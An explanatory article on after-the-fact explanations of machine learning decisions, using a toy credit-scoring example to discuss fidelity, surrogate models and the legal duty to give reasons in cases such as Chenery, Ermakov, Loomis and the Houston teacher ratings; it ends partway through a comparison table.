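# Explaining machine learning decisions after the fact: overall logic, local explanations and examples

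## A refused loan and three ways to explain it

An after-the-fact explanation of a machine learning decision is one made separately, after the model has been built or has given its result. Researchers mostly call it a post hoc explanation, or sometimes post facto. Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, and many of those models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have developed methods that take a finished model and produce something readable, such as a summary of how it behaves, the main factors behind one result, or a few comparable cases. Laws in Europe and the United States require some of these decision-makers to give reasons for a refusal, and lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether post hoc explanations can meet that requirement.

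### How a model turns down an applicant

A machine learning model is a procedure that a computer fits to past cases, called the training data, and then uses to make predictions about new ones. A lender's training data would include what it knew about each earlier borrower at the time and whether that person repaid. Each piece of information the model uses about a person is a feature. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists some features behind the credit scores of the American company FICO: the average age of a person's accounts, the number of accounts in good standing, the frequency of late payments, and the debt ratio.

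The model gives each new applicant a numerical score. The lender sets a threshold that turns this score into a yes or a no, much as a spam filter discards any message whose predicted chance of being spam is above some level.

Training finds only correlations. A later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it will score well on new pictures of the same sort. Someone therefore has to construct an explanation for a credit decision from the model's behaviour, because the model contains no list of reasons, in the everyday sense, to print out.

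Researchers often call an unreadable model a black box, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the phrase covers two situations. Sometimes the model is a trade secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is proprietary and takes in more than 130 factors. In other cases the function is too complicated for any human to follow, including the model's owner. A neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, one prediction can take millions of multiplications. The developers can inspect every one of those numbers and still be unable to explain how they produce the prediction. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False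 Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, conclude that only the full model with all its weights describes the complete mechanism of such a network, which means that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

People can understand some models by reading them directly, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points table with a handful of rows. These models need no separate explanation. Readability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton notes that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

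### Ana's application

A small invented model shows how the explanations differ. Its three features are yearly income in thousands of euros (I), the number of missed payments on record (M), and the number of whole years at the current address (A).

Score = 40 + I − 15M + 2A, less a further 10 if M is at least 1 and A is under 2.

The lender approves anyone who scores 70 or more. Ana earns 38,000 euros, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 40 + 38 − 15 + 2 = 65. The extra deduction also applies to her and lowers her score to 55, so the lender refuses the loan.

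The extra deduction is there to make the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. A first missed payment takes 15 points from a settled applicant and 25 from someone who moved recently, whereas without the deduction it would take 15 from everyone. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on explaining models of this kind of tabular data, attributes the unreadability of black boxes mainly to high complexity and non-linear relationships, and Ana's model has only one such complication. Real models can have hundreds of features, dependencies among many of them, and no formula that a person could read. The toy model is deliberately readable so that one can check any explanation of Ana's refusal against what the model computes.

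### Three kinds of explanation

The lender could truthfully tell Ana that she scored 55 and needed 70, but this would be nearly useless. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, discuss a bank that tells a refused applicant, in effect, that the algorithm's output was "no". They grant that this may be a reason for the refusal, but compare it to telling a child "because I said so", since it gives no insight into how the result came about.

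An overall-logic explanation, usually called global in the literature, describes how the model treats everyone. For the credit model it might be: "The score rises with income and years at the address and falls with missed payments, and a missed payment counts more against people who have moved in the last two years." It does not mention Ana. Nobody could write that sentence by reading a real model's formula, so a common approach is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and read that instead.

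A local explanation gives the reasons for a model's result for one person. For example, "Ana's missed payment did most to keep her under the threshold; without it she would have scored 80." This explanation applies only to Ana. Some local explanations, called feature attributions, give each feature a share of the result. Others, called counterfactual explanations, describe what change in the person's data would have changed the result. Ana's explanation combines elements of both.

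An example-based explanation points to other cases: "An applicant who earns 40,000 euros, with one missed payment and one year at the address, scored 57 and also received a refusal." These cases may be people similar to Ana, typical approved or refused applicants, or training records that influenced the result. Doctors argue this way when they cite case studies to support a treatment. This example doesn't identify a decisive feature, so Ana has to work out which of her similarities to the other applicant mattered.

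All three sentences are true of the same refusal. Ana could receive any one of them and be unable to guess the other two.

### Where the division comes from

Lipton's paper made one half of this scheme standard. It separates transparency, or how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts further useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. The post hoc methods it discusses are explanations in words, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example. Lipton added that the division "is not absolute".

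Surveys of explanation methods also distinguish overall from local accounts. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) define global methods as those that explain "the overall logic of a black-box model" and local methods as those that explain the decision for a specific instance. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), has almost exactly the three kinds above, under the names global-scope, local-scope and example-based.

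Authors disagree, though, on how to divide these categories. The 2025 survey classifies counterfactual explanations as example-based, presumably because "an applicant just like you but with no missed payment" is a sort of example. Molnar's chapter classifies them as local methods. It also splits up the example-based methods, putting typical cases under global methods and influential training records under methods for neural networks, and Molnar acknowledges that the lines are blurry. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) counts examples and counter-examples among the local explanations.

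*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) probably has the tidiest answer. It treats scope (global or local) and format (features, examples or ordinary language) as separate questions, instead of dividing explanations into three parallel kinds. The applicant who scored 57 is then a local explanation in the format of an example, and a gallery of typical refused applicants is a global one. There is still a practical case for keeping examples apart, because an example gives a person somebody else's file to compare with her own, whereas the other two kinds give her a statement about features.

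The term "post hoc" is also ambiguous. Chung and colleagues reserve it for local explanations. They call global ones *ex ante* because one can characterise a model as a whole before it has processed any particular case, and Ana could indeed have read the overall account before she applied. Bodria and colleagues, Molnar and *ReasonX* all use the broader sense, in which "after" means after training, so all three kinds of explanation count as post hoc.

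### Fidelity, and how a clear explanation can be false

Suppose the lender gives Ana a simpler overall account: "We refuse people who have missed a payment and approve everyone else." She would understand it at once, and it fits her own case. To check how well it describes the model, we can compare its decisions with the model's for other applicants.

| Applicant | I | M | A | Score | Model's result | Rule's result |
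|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38 | 1 | 1 | 55 | refuse | refuse |
| B | 40 | 1 | 1 | 57 | refuse | refuse |
| C | 60 | 1 | 5 | 95 | approve | refuse |
| D | 30 | 0 | 3 | 76 | approve | approve |
| E | 45 | 0 | 0 | 85 | approve | approve |

The rule agrees with the model on four applicants out of five, so its fidelity on this group is 80%. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation agrees with the model it describes. Craven and Shavlik used this measure in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They fitted small decision trees to imitate neural networks on four tasks, then counted how often tree and network gave the same answer on cases held back for testing. Agreement ranged from 85.7% for recognising DNA sequences to 95.9% for a task about congressional voting records.

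Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares predictions with what happens in the world. If Ana's missed payment is a clerical error, an explanation that attributes the refusal to the missed payment still has high fidelity, because the model did use that entry.

When the model returns a number, one can also measure how far the surrogate's predictions are from the model's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. Other work averages the squared gap between the two predictions. Both measures depend on which cases are compared, as Burger (2026) shows in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* with an artificial two-feature problem. Burger picked 50 points where a neural network was close to undecided, fitted a simple surrogate around each, and tested the surrogates on fresh points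 nearby. The average squared gap in predicted probability was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 among the test points closest to the case being explained, where a local explanation has to be right. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 23 percentage points overall and 33 close to the case.

Rudin argues that if explanations have 90% fidelity, 10% of them are wrong, and nobody who receives one can tell whether theirs is one of them. Applicant C is the one in the table whom the rule describes wrongly.

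Higher fidelity would not fully fix this, because an explanation can match a model's results without matching how the model reaches them. If every applicant with under two years at their address happened to rent and everyone else owned, a formula that took the extra 10 points off "renters who have missed a payment" would give every applicant the same score as the credit model. But the model has no field for renting, so if Ana bought the flat she rents, the model would still deduct the points.

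Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

An explanation can also make a model look better than it is. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can match all of a model's results and still mislead people about whether to trust it, then tested this on experts in law and criminal justice. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and a readable explanation of it that mentioned neither and instead cited things like earlier jail terms. Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules. *Enhancing Understanding of Language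 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. Readers generally cannot check whether an explanation is faithful without access to the model.

Besold and Uckelman argue that an everyday explanation need only approximate the truth, as long as it is relevant to the question and leaves the person better able to act. Scientists, after all, use approximate models all the time. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept the comparison and conclude from it that a person who receives a simplified account of a model needs to know roughly where that account fails. Newtonian physics serves engineers well because they have this knowledge about it. The lender would therefore have to tell Ana that the missed-payment rule fails for well-paid applicants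 with one missed payment and for some badly paid applicants with none.

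## What a duty to give reasons requires

Suppose the lender drops its simplified rule and accurately tells Ana that her missed payment took 25 points off her score, and that she would have got the loan without that deduction. She now knows what caused the refusal, but not why one missed payment should count for so much or whether the lender was entitled to count it at all. Whether this explanation is enough depends on the purpose of a duty to give reasons.

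### Cause, reason and justification

The cause of a decision is whatever produced it. In Ana's case, that is the "1" in the missed-payments field, together with the formula and the threshold. A reason is a consideration the decider treats as counting for or against something, such as "people who have missed a payment are more likely to miss another". A justification explains why the decision was right under the applicable rules. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to add that the record is accurate, that the lender may lawfully use it, and that the evidence on repayment supports giving it so much weight.

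If the missed payment is a clerical error, the cause of the decision doesn't change. The reason is still sensible in general, but it doesn't apply to Ana, and the justification fails. A method that examines only the model cannot detect the error, because the model's input is just a "1", with no information about where it came from.

Lawyers tend to use the word "reasons" broadly. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) defines legal reason-giving as explanation and justification together. It also quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed in his mid-1990s article *Giving Reasons* that people who give a reason for a decision typically supply "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself".

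Giving a reason for a decision commits a person to more than the case in front of them. A teacher who rejects an essay "because the deadline has passed" implies that lateness counts against every late essay. If she accepts one from another student the next day, the first student can fairly ask what the difference was. She may have a good answer, but she owes the student an explanation.

"We refused you because you missed a payment" commits the lender in the same way, but the lender cannot keep that commitment, because Applicant C also missed a payment and got the loan. The lender could stand by a more careful reason, such as that a missed payment counts heavily against an applicant whose income and time at the address don't make up for it. Most local explanations commit the lender to much less. The lender can tell Ana that she lost 25 points and still take 15 from the next applicant for the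 same thing, or, with a more complicated model, none.

### Who owes reasons, and why

People don't have to explain every decision they make. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) surveyed American law and found that three conditions usually hold when someone must explain a decision: the decision affects another person, it would be useful to know whether it was a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. For example, an investor who loses her own money doesn't have to explain her strategy to anyone, but she may have to explain it to a client if she loses the client's money.

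Beyond that, the law is uneven. A government agency that adopts a new policy must explain it publicly, but when someone challenges one of its individual decisions, it often needs to show only that the decision was not arbitrary. Some national security decisions need no explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence but can rule on a request for a hearing with almost no explanation. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One argument for this exemption is that jurors who had to answer to the public might favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute part of this unevenness to historical accident.

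Private firms usually have to explain a decision only after someone brings a claim supported by some evidence. In some discrimination claims, such as those over employment or housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group can be enough to shift the burden to the firm. Needing evidence first is a problem for someone like Ana, who may need the explanation to find out that there was an error. Statutes on credit refusals in the United States and on automated decisions in Europe partly solve this problem by requiring an explanation without proof of a mistake.

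The most practical purpose of giving reasons is to let people challenge decisions. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, quotes an English judgment that the losing party should know why they lost and be able to consider an appeal. Reasons also expose plain mistakes, since an applicant who has never missed a payment will spot the error if the reasons cite one. A court also needs the reasons in order to review the decision.

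Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add purposes that don't depend on an appeal. An official who knows she will have to write down her reasons is likely to take more care, and may discover that they don't justify the decision. Giving reasons also treats the person affected as someone who is owed an explanation, which is why it matters even in a supreme court, where the loser can't appeal. Finally, reasons make decisions easier to accept and so strengthen the decider's authority. This last effect is troublesome because a false reason can produce it too.

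Under the usual English standard, reasons may be brief and need to cover only the main issues in dispute. But the reader must be able to understand why the decision went as it did, and must not be left in substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error. "You scored 55 and needed 70" would meet neither requirement. The standard comes from a planning case, *South Buckinghamshire District Council v Porter*, and the Upper Tribunal applied it to immigration in *R (Ellis) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020).

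### Reasons that arrive late

Courts are wary of reasons that a decision-maker produces only after someone has complained. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While a utility holding company was reorganising under the supervision of the Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, its managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud, but it ordered the managers to surrender those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while the other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company. It claimed to be applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

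The Supreme Court found that courts had set no such rule for company managers. The Commission then defended the order on a new ground, its long experience of the power that managers hold during a reorganisation. That might have been a good argument, but the Commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order, and the Court held that it must judge an agency's order on the grounds in the record.

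A higher court will uphold a correct result that a lower court reached for a wrong reason, because the higher court could have supplied the right reason itself. It cannot do this for an agency when Congress has given the judgment to the agency alone. The Commission reconsidered and, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it when the case came back in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court let the order stand. The managers gained only a decision that the responsible body had actually made on the stated ground.

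England has a similar rule. According to vLex's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the council refused to house Andrei Ermakov in January 1994 because it considered him intentionally homeless, having left accommodation in Greece where he could reasonably have stayed. Statute required the council to give its reasons with the decision. By June it had admitted that the reason in its letter was inaccurate, and its principal homelessness officer gave fundamentally different reasons in a sworn statement. The Court of Appeal refused to rely on the statement and held that Ermakov was entitled to have the decision quashed. According to a longer extract, in *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, later evidence can correct a transcription error, restore an omitted word or clarify an obscure phrase, but its function is generally "elucidation not fundamental alteration,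 confirmation not contradiction".

A court may refuse to admit a late explanation even if it is true. *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) describes a 2013 case in which Cornwall Council had approved 25 houses in a village where its policy allowed about 12. The council stated in its written reasons that the scheme complied with the policy. In court it produced evidence that the committee had known the scheme did not comply, and the first judge believed this. The Court of Appeal held that he should not have accepted the evidence, because an authority cannot normally contradict its own official record. The post describes this as a sort of deal. Courts reviewing public decisions rarely hear witnesses, so they usually accept the authority's version of the facts, and in exchange the authority is bound by what it wrote down.

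*Ellis* shows the limits of giving reasons late. The Home Office gave a man three more years' permission to stay in Britain, although its policy was that someone in his position would normally get permanent permission. Its letter didn't explain the difference. Eight months later, when the case was already in court, the Home Office sent another letter citing his criminal record. The Upper Tribunal held that the second letter couldn't clarify the original reasons, since there had been none, but that it was a lawful new decision. The man therefore still lost.

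### Is a computed explanation a late invention?

These rules bind public authorities, and Ana's lender is a private company. But the suspicion behind the rules seems to apply to the lender too, because an explanation that a separate program produces after the model has given its result looks a lot like the housing officer's statement.

The comparison is unfair to the program in one respect. "After the fact" means something different to a court than to a computer scientist. If the lender runs the explanation program a second after the model and prints the output in the refusal letter, a lawyer would regard this as a reason given at the time. A model's calculation can also be repeated exactly, unlike an official's train of thought. Anyone with the formula and Ana's data can take out the missed payment and get 80, in June as well as in January, so the later explanation still reports something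 that really happened. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count this repeatability as an advantage of machines over people, whose after-the-fact accounts of their own decisions are notoriously inaccurate.

But they also point out that someone has to plan for this. A doctor who wrote nothing down can still try to explain a diagnosis later, but a system that has deleted its inputs can't reconstruct its decision. If the lender has retrained its model since January, running Ana's data through the new version explains what would be, in the terms of *Ellis*, a fresh decision rather than the one made about her at the time.

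The missed-payment rule from Ana's earlier letter is much closer to an invention. It gives the right answer for Ana, but the model never applied it to her or anyone else.

Accurate explanations also leave the lender room to choose. Ana would also have reached the threshold with 15,000 euros more income, or with three more years at her address. If she protests that she never missed a payment, the lender can reply that her income was 15,000 euros too low. That describes the calculation correctly but is deeply misleading, because she would have passed on her present income if the record had been corrected. A lender that chooses among true explanations after hearing the complaint has much the same freedom that the courts denied to Westminster. The obvious remedy is for the lender to commit to an explanation method in advance and store its output with the decision.

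*Chenery* raises a harder problem. The Court wanted to know that the responsible body had itself adopted the ground for its order. When a lender uses a model trained on past cases, quite possibly nobody there ever decided that recent movers should lose ten extra points for a missed payment. The pattern came from training, and the lender put the model to use. An explanation could then report the cause of a refusal perfectly even though nobody had ever considered that cause as a reason to refuse.

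### The case against technical explanations

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of this sort cannot do the work of legal reasons. In outline:

1. The law requires reasons in order to improve decisions, to make challenges possible, to respect the people involved and to support the decider's authority.
2. Reasons improve decisions by acting on a human decider, who slows down and worries about what others will think.
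3. A model does neither. It produces a prediction, and the explanation computed from it has no effect on that prediction.
4. A challenge requires an explanation that a layperson can understand and rely on. Current methods produce clues that an expert still has to interpret, and the company producing them often has interests opposed to the recipient's.
5. A machine has no agency of its own to express by giving reasons, and it is doubtful whether it can acknowledge anyone else's.
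6. What remains is authority. Explanations can increase people's trust in a system whether or not the trust is deserved.

They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do the recipients more harm than good.

The third step is the weakest, because the people who build and buy models worry about their reputations even though models don't. A manager who knows that every refusal letter must name the main factors behind the decision has a motive to remove from the model any factor that would look absurd or illegal in print. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues grant that such an effect may exist but suppose it is probably small, without offering evidence either way. The fourth step is a claim about the methods available in 2023 and the people who read their output, so experiments can test it. The sixth is much harder to dismiss, because the experts in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment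 readily trusted a misleading explanation.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reaches a related conclusion about credit scoring, that lawyers should read the right to explanation broadly, so that it includes a legal justification. Górski argues that "explanation" in computer science is a technical term that grew out of developers' needs, while consumers need knowledge they can act on to protect their interests. In Górski's view, neither raw output from explanation methods nor a bare statement that the lender used AI gives them that knowledge. Górski calls the goal "justifiable AI". The lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them to the result by a chain of argument.

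Górski uses the judge as an example of how to give reasons. A judgment is expected to justify the decision, not to describe the judge's brain activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone arrived at a result (the context of discovery) from how they defend it (the context of justification). Górski adds that a Polish court that consults an expert cannot simply announce that the expert has decided the case, and thinks that a bank that buys a credit score from another company should be held to the same expectation.

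The premises don't establish that only a legal justification is enough. Ana can act on "without the missed payment you would have scored 80", which is neither raw output nor a legal justification. She would certainly need more, though, to argue that the lender gives missed payments too much weight.

Separating discovery from justification too cleanly is also risky. A judge may leave out her mood, but the grounds in her judgment are supposed to be the ones she decided on. Westminster lost because its stated reasons were unrelated to its real ones. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write the justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against fabrication. Unless something ties such a text to what the credit model computed, it would have the same flaw as the housing officer's statement, however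 fluent it was.

### Zerilli's reply

The philosopher John Zerilli thinks critics hold machines to a standard no human decision-maker meets. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains during the vote, but residents would learn far more from hearing that most members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities. That reason leaves out nearly everything that happened in the members' heads, yet people accept such reasons from public bodies every day. Zerilli argues that a similarly incomplete account should normally be enough for a machine that makes decisions in a human's place, if its workings are no harder to trace than a brain's.

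Zerilli thinks such an account must be short enough to grasp and must let people predict what the system will do in other cases appreciably better than chance. For example, one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. "There was snow, so it's a wolf" drastically simplifies a neural network, yet anyone who knows about wolves can see from it that the classification was unjustified. He says that such an explanation helps someone who knows the relevant standards, such as those for sentencing or prudent lending, judge whether a decision was right, but doesn't make the decision right.

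He also accepts that some cases need more than the model's reasons. A medical model may show that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, which nobody could discover from the model's reasons alone. Sometimes nobody can explain a strange correlation, and then even a detailed account of the model won't settle whether a decision based on that correlation was justified.

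The comparison with human reasons is persuasive against anyone who demands a complete account of the network, but it is less reassuring about the explanations people actually receive. Zerilli wants machine explanations to predict at least as well as human ones, but concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well human ones predict. The missed-payment rule arguably meets this standard, but that does not help applicant C. Zerilli also argues that machines, unlike officials, have no hidden motives. This may be true of the credit model, but the lender chooses which explanation to send and can have hidden motives for that choice.

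### Five tests

The court cases and the arguments on both sides suggest five questions to ask of any explanation that a person receives for a refusal.

1. Is it true to the actual decision? It has to describe what the model did with this person's data at the time. A rule that merely gives the same answer is not enough.
2. Is it specific to the person? "Missed payments lower the score" could go to every applicant, including those who got the loan.
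3. Can the person understand it without hiring a statistician?
4. Can the person use it for a challenge? Ana needs to know which entry to dispute, or which factor to attack as irrelevant or unlawful. She also needs enough of the lender's rules to argue that the refusal was wrong even if every entry is correct.
5. Can an outsider check it? A court, a regulator or an independent expert should be able to compare the explanation with a stored record of the decision. "Your missed payment took 25 points off your score" fails this test if the only evidence for it is the lender's word.

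## Explaining the overall logic of a model

If Ana doubts what the lender tells her about her score, her obvious next step is to ask for the model. People in her position usually ask for "the algorithm", which can mean at least four things.

She might mean the source code, the program that runs when the lender processes an application. For a model fitted to past cases, the code can be uninformative, because the code for a neural network looks much the same whether it grades loans or recognises birds. The networks differ in their weights, the numbers produced by training. So she might want the formula with its weights, which is one line for the toy model and a file of millions of numbers for a large network. She might want a description of the factors, such as "we consider income, payment history and time at the address". Or she might want test results showing how often approved applicants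 repaid and whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than about others.

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) count many kinds of disclosure as overall explanations, from source code and training data to a plain overview like Google's account of how its search engine works. They think a lawsuit over a serious accident would probably require the code, while a descriptive overview might be enough for most everyday purposes. Public bodies' decisions fall between these extremes, and courts have disagreed about what those bodies have to disclose.

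### Houston's teachers

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. Roughly, EVAAS compares how much a teacher's pupils improved on standardised tests with the statewide average, then divides the difference by a measure of its statistical uncertainty. A result under −2 counted as "well below" expectations. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and added low scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract.

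SAS kept its code secret, even from the district. Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of their pupils, and the share of each pupil's teaching that the system credited to them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas thought this was too little. Under existing case law, a district that dismisses a teacher must tell her why in enough detail for her to show any error. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over urine tests and whose samples no longer existed, so could not be retested. The controllers had learned how the laboratory generally worked and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court still found the process unfair.

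The district admitted that a teacher could not recompute her own score. The teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher did, could not do it either. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everybody else's scores. A teacher would therefore have needed all the other teachers' data, as well as the formula, to verify her own score. Very small errors could change a teacher's rating, since −2.01 and −1.99 fell into different bands.

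The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they are rational. They therefore had a strong claim to check what caused a dismissal, but a very weak claim to have the method justified.

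The judge didn't order SAS to publish anything. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". He ruled only that the district could not win this claim without a trial, and the parties settled before one took place. According to the union's announcement, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers said that this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

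### Eric Loomis's sentence

Ten months before the Houston ruling, another American court had allowed the use of a secret score. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS bar charts that put him at high risk of reoffending on all three of the program's scales. The judge cited the risk assessment as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not verify the score because its developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how the program weighed the factors.

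The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) answered that Loomis could check what went into the score. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as his number of arrests (12), and he could have disputed any of them or argued from other evidence that the score was wrong. This is like showing Ana that her file contains one missed payment without telling her that it took 25 points off her score. She could catch a clerical error that way, but neither she nor Loomis could discover that the program had mishandled a correct entry or given it an absurd weight.

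The court chose restrictions and warnings over disclosure. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.

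Judges therefore had to rely on mixed test results from other places. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study for the same department found COMPAS reliable, although its scale for violent offences did not meet the conventional standard.

The Houston judge cited *Loomis* in a footnote as a case about a "non-determinative factor". This is probably the best way to reconcile the two rulings, because secrecy is more tolerable when the score doesn't decide the outcome. But the Wisconsin court's finding that the score carried "little or no weight" relies heavily on the sentencing judge's statement, at a later hearing, that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. An assurance given after someone has complained is close to the kind of evidence that the English court distrusted in Ermakov's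 housing case. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

### The rule behind the software

Italian judges have asked for much more. Under a 2015 hiring plan, the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to permanent posts around the country. Some upper secondary teachers ended up in lower secondary schools in distant provinces, teaching subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, colleagues who ranked below them got posts near home, and nobody could tell the teachers why.

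Their case reached Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, whose *Sentenza 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019) recommends automation for large repetitive tasks. But the court held that the program was an administrative rule that people had made and written in mathematics, so it had to meet the same standards as any other rule. The public must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. Publishing the code would not have been enough, because the authority must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can follow.

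The ministry was back in December over a program that had transferred teachers between provinces. It argued that the algorithm was simply its own directives in mathematical form. In the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the judges replied that the ministry had assumed this when it needed to prove it. The April judgment could point to an apparent breach of a statute that told the ministry to follow the teachers' preferences. In December the judges held that the impossibility of understanding how the program had allocated the posts was enough to make the procedure unlawful. They also rejected the software companies' claim to confidentiality, since a firm that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. (A private lender's trade secrets raise a separate question under European data protection law.)

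French legislation imposes similar duties. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a public authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so, and on request it must give the person the algorithm's rules and main characteristics. A 2017 decree specifies that the authority must explain, in intelligible form, how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and the parameters "and, where appropriate, their weighting" as applied to that person. The last item goes beyond overall logic because it shows how the rule worked in that person's case. The decree exempts secrets protected by law.

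The Italian requirement assumes that there is a legal rule behind the formula. This is reasonable for a program that allocates teaching posts, because officials chose the priorities and programmers wrote them down. It fits Ana's lender less well, because there may well be nobody there who chose the patterns its model learned in training. The French Constitutional Council considered a related problem in 2018, when it held that an authority must be able to explain in detail how an algorithm treated the person concerned. It concluded that an authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Officials could perhaps comply by approving a fixed model after training, but they would still need to know what they were approving. If the model were too complex to read, someone would have to work that out from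 its behaviour.

### Imitating the model

One way to do this is to fit a surrogate, such as the decision trees that Craven and Shavlik's program Trepan fitted to neural networks in 1996. The general procedure for a credit model would be:

1. Take a set of applicants and record the model's decision on each. Whether they later repaid is irrelevant, because the tree is supposed to imitate the model.
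2. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the approvals from the refusals.
3. Repeat this within each of the two groups, and so on, until the tree is as large as people can comfortably read.
4. Measure the tree's fidelity on applicants who played no part in building it.

After a few questions each group contains very few applicants, so the choice of the next question becomes unreliable. Trepan deals with this by inventing more. It generates artificial cases that fit the branch in question and runs the network on them, which is possible because the network will produce a result for any input. It then extends the branch with the largest value of

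reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity covers only those cases. In other words, it works first on the places where the tree makes the most mistakes.

The table compares the credit model with two very small surrogates on ten applicants. Income is again in thousands of euros, and the threshold is 70.

| Applicant | I | M | A | Score | Model | "Approve if no missed payments" | "Approve if income is at least 44" |
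|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ana) | 38 | 1 | 1 | 55 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 6 | 97 | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 4 | 60 | 1 | 5 | 95 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 4 | 53 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 3 | 96 | approve | approve | approve |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 67 | refuse | approve | refuse |
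| 8 | 42 | 1 | 1 | 59 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 9 | 55 | 0 | 10 | 115 | approve | approve | approve |
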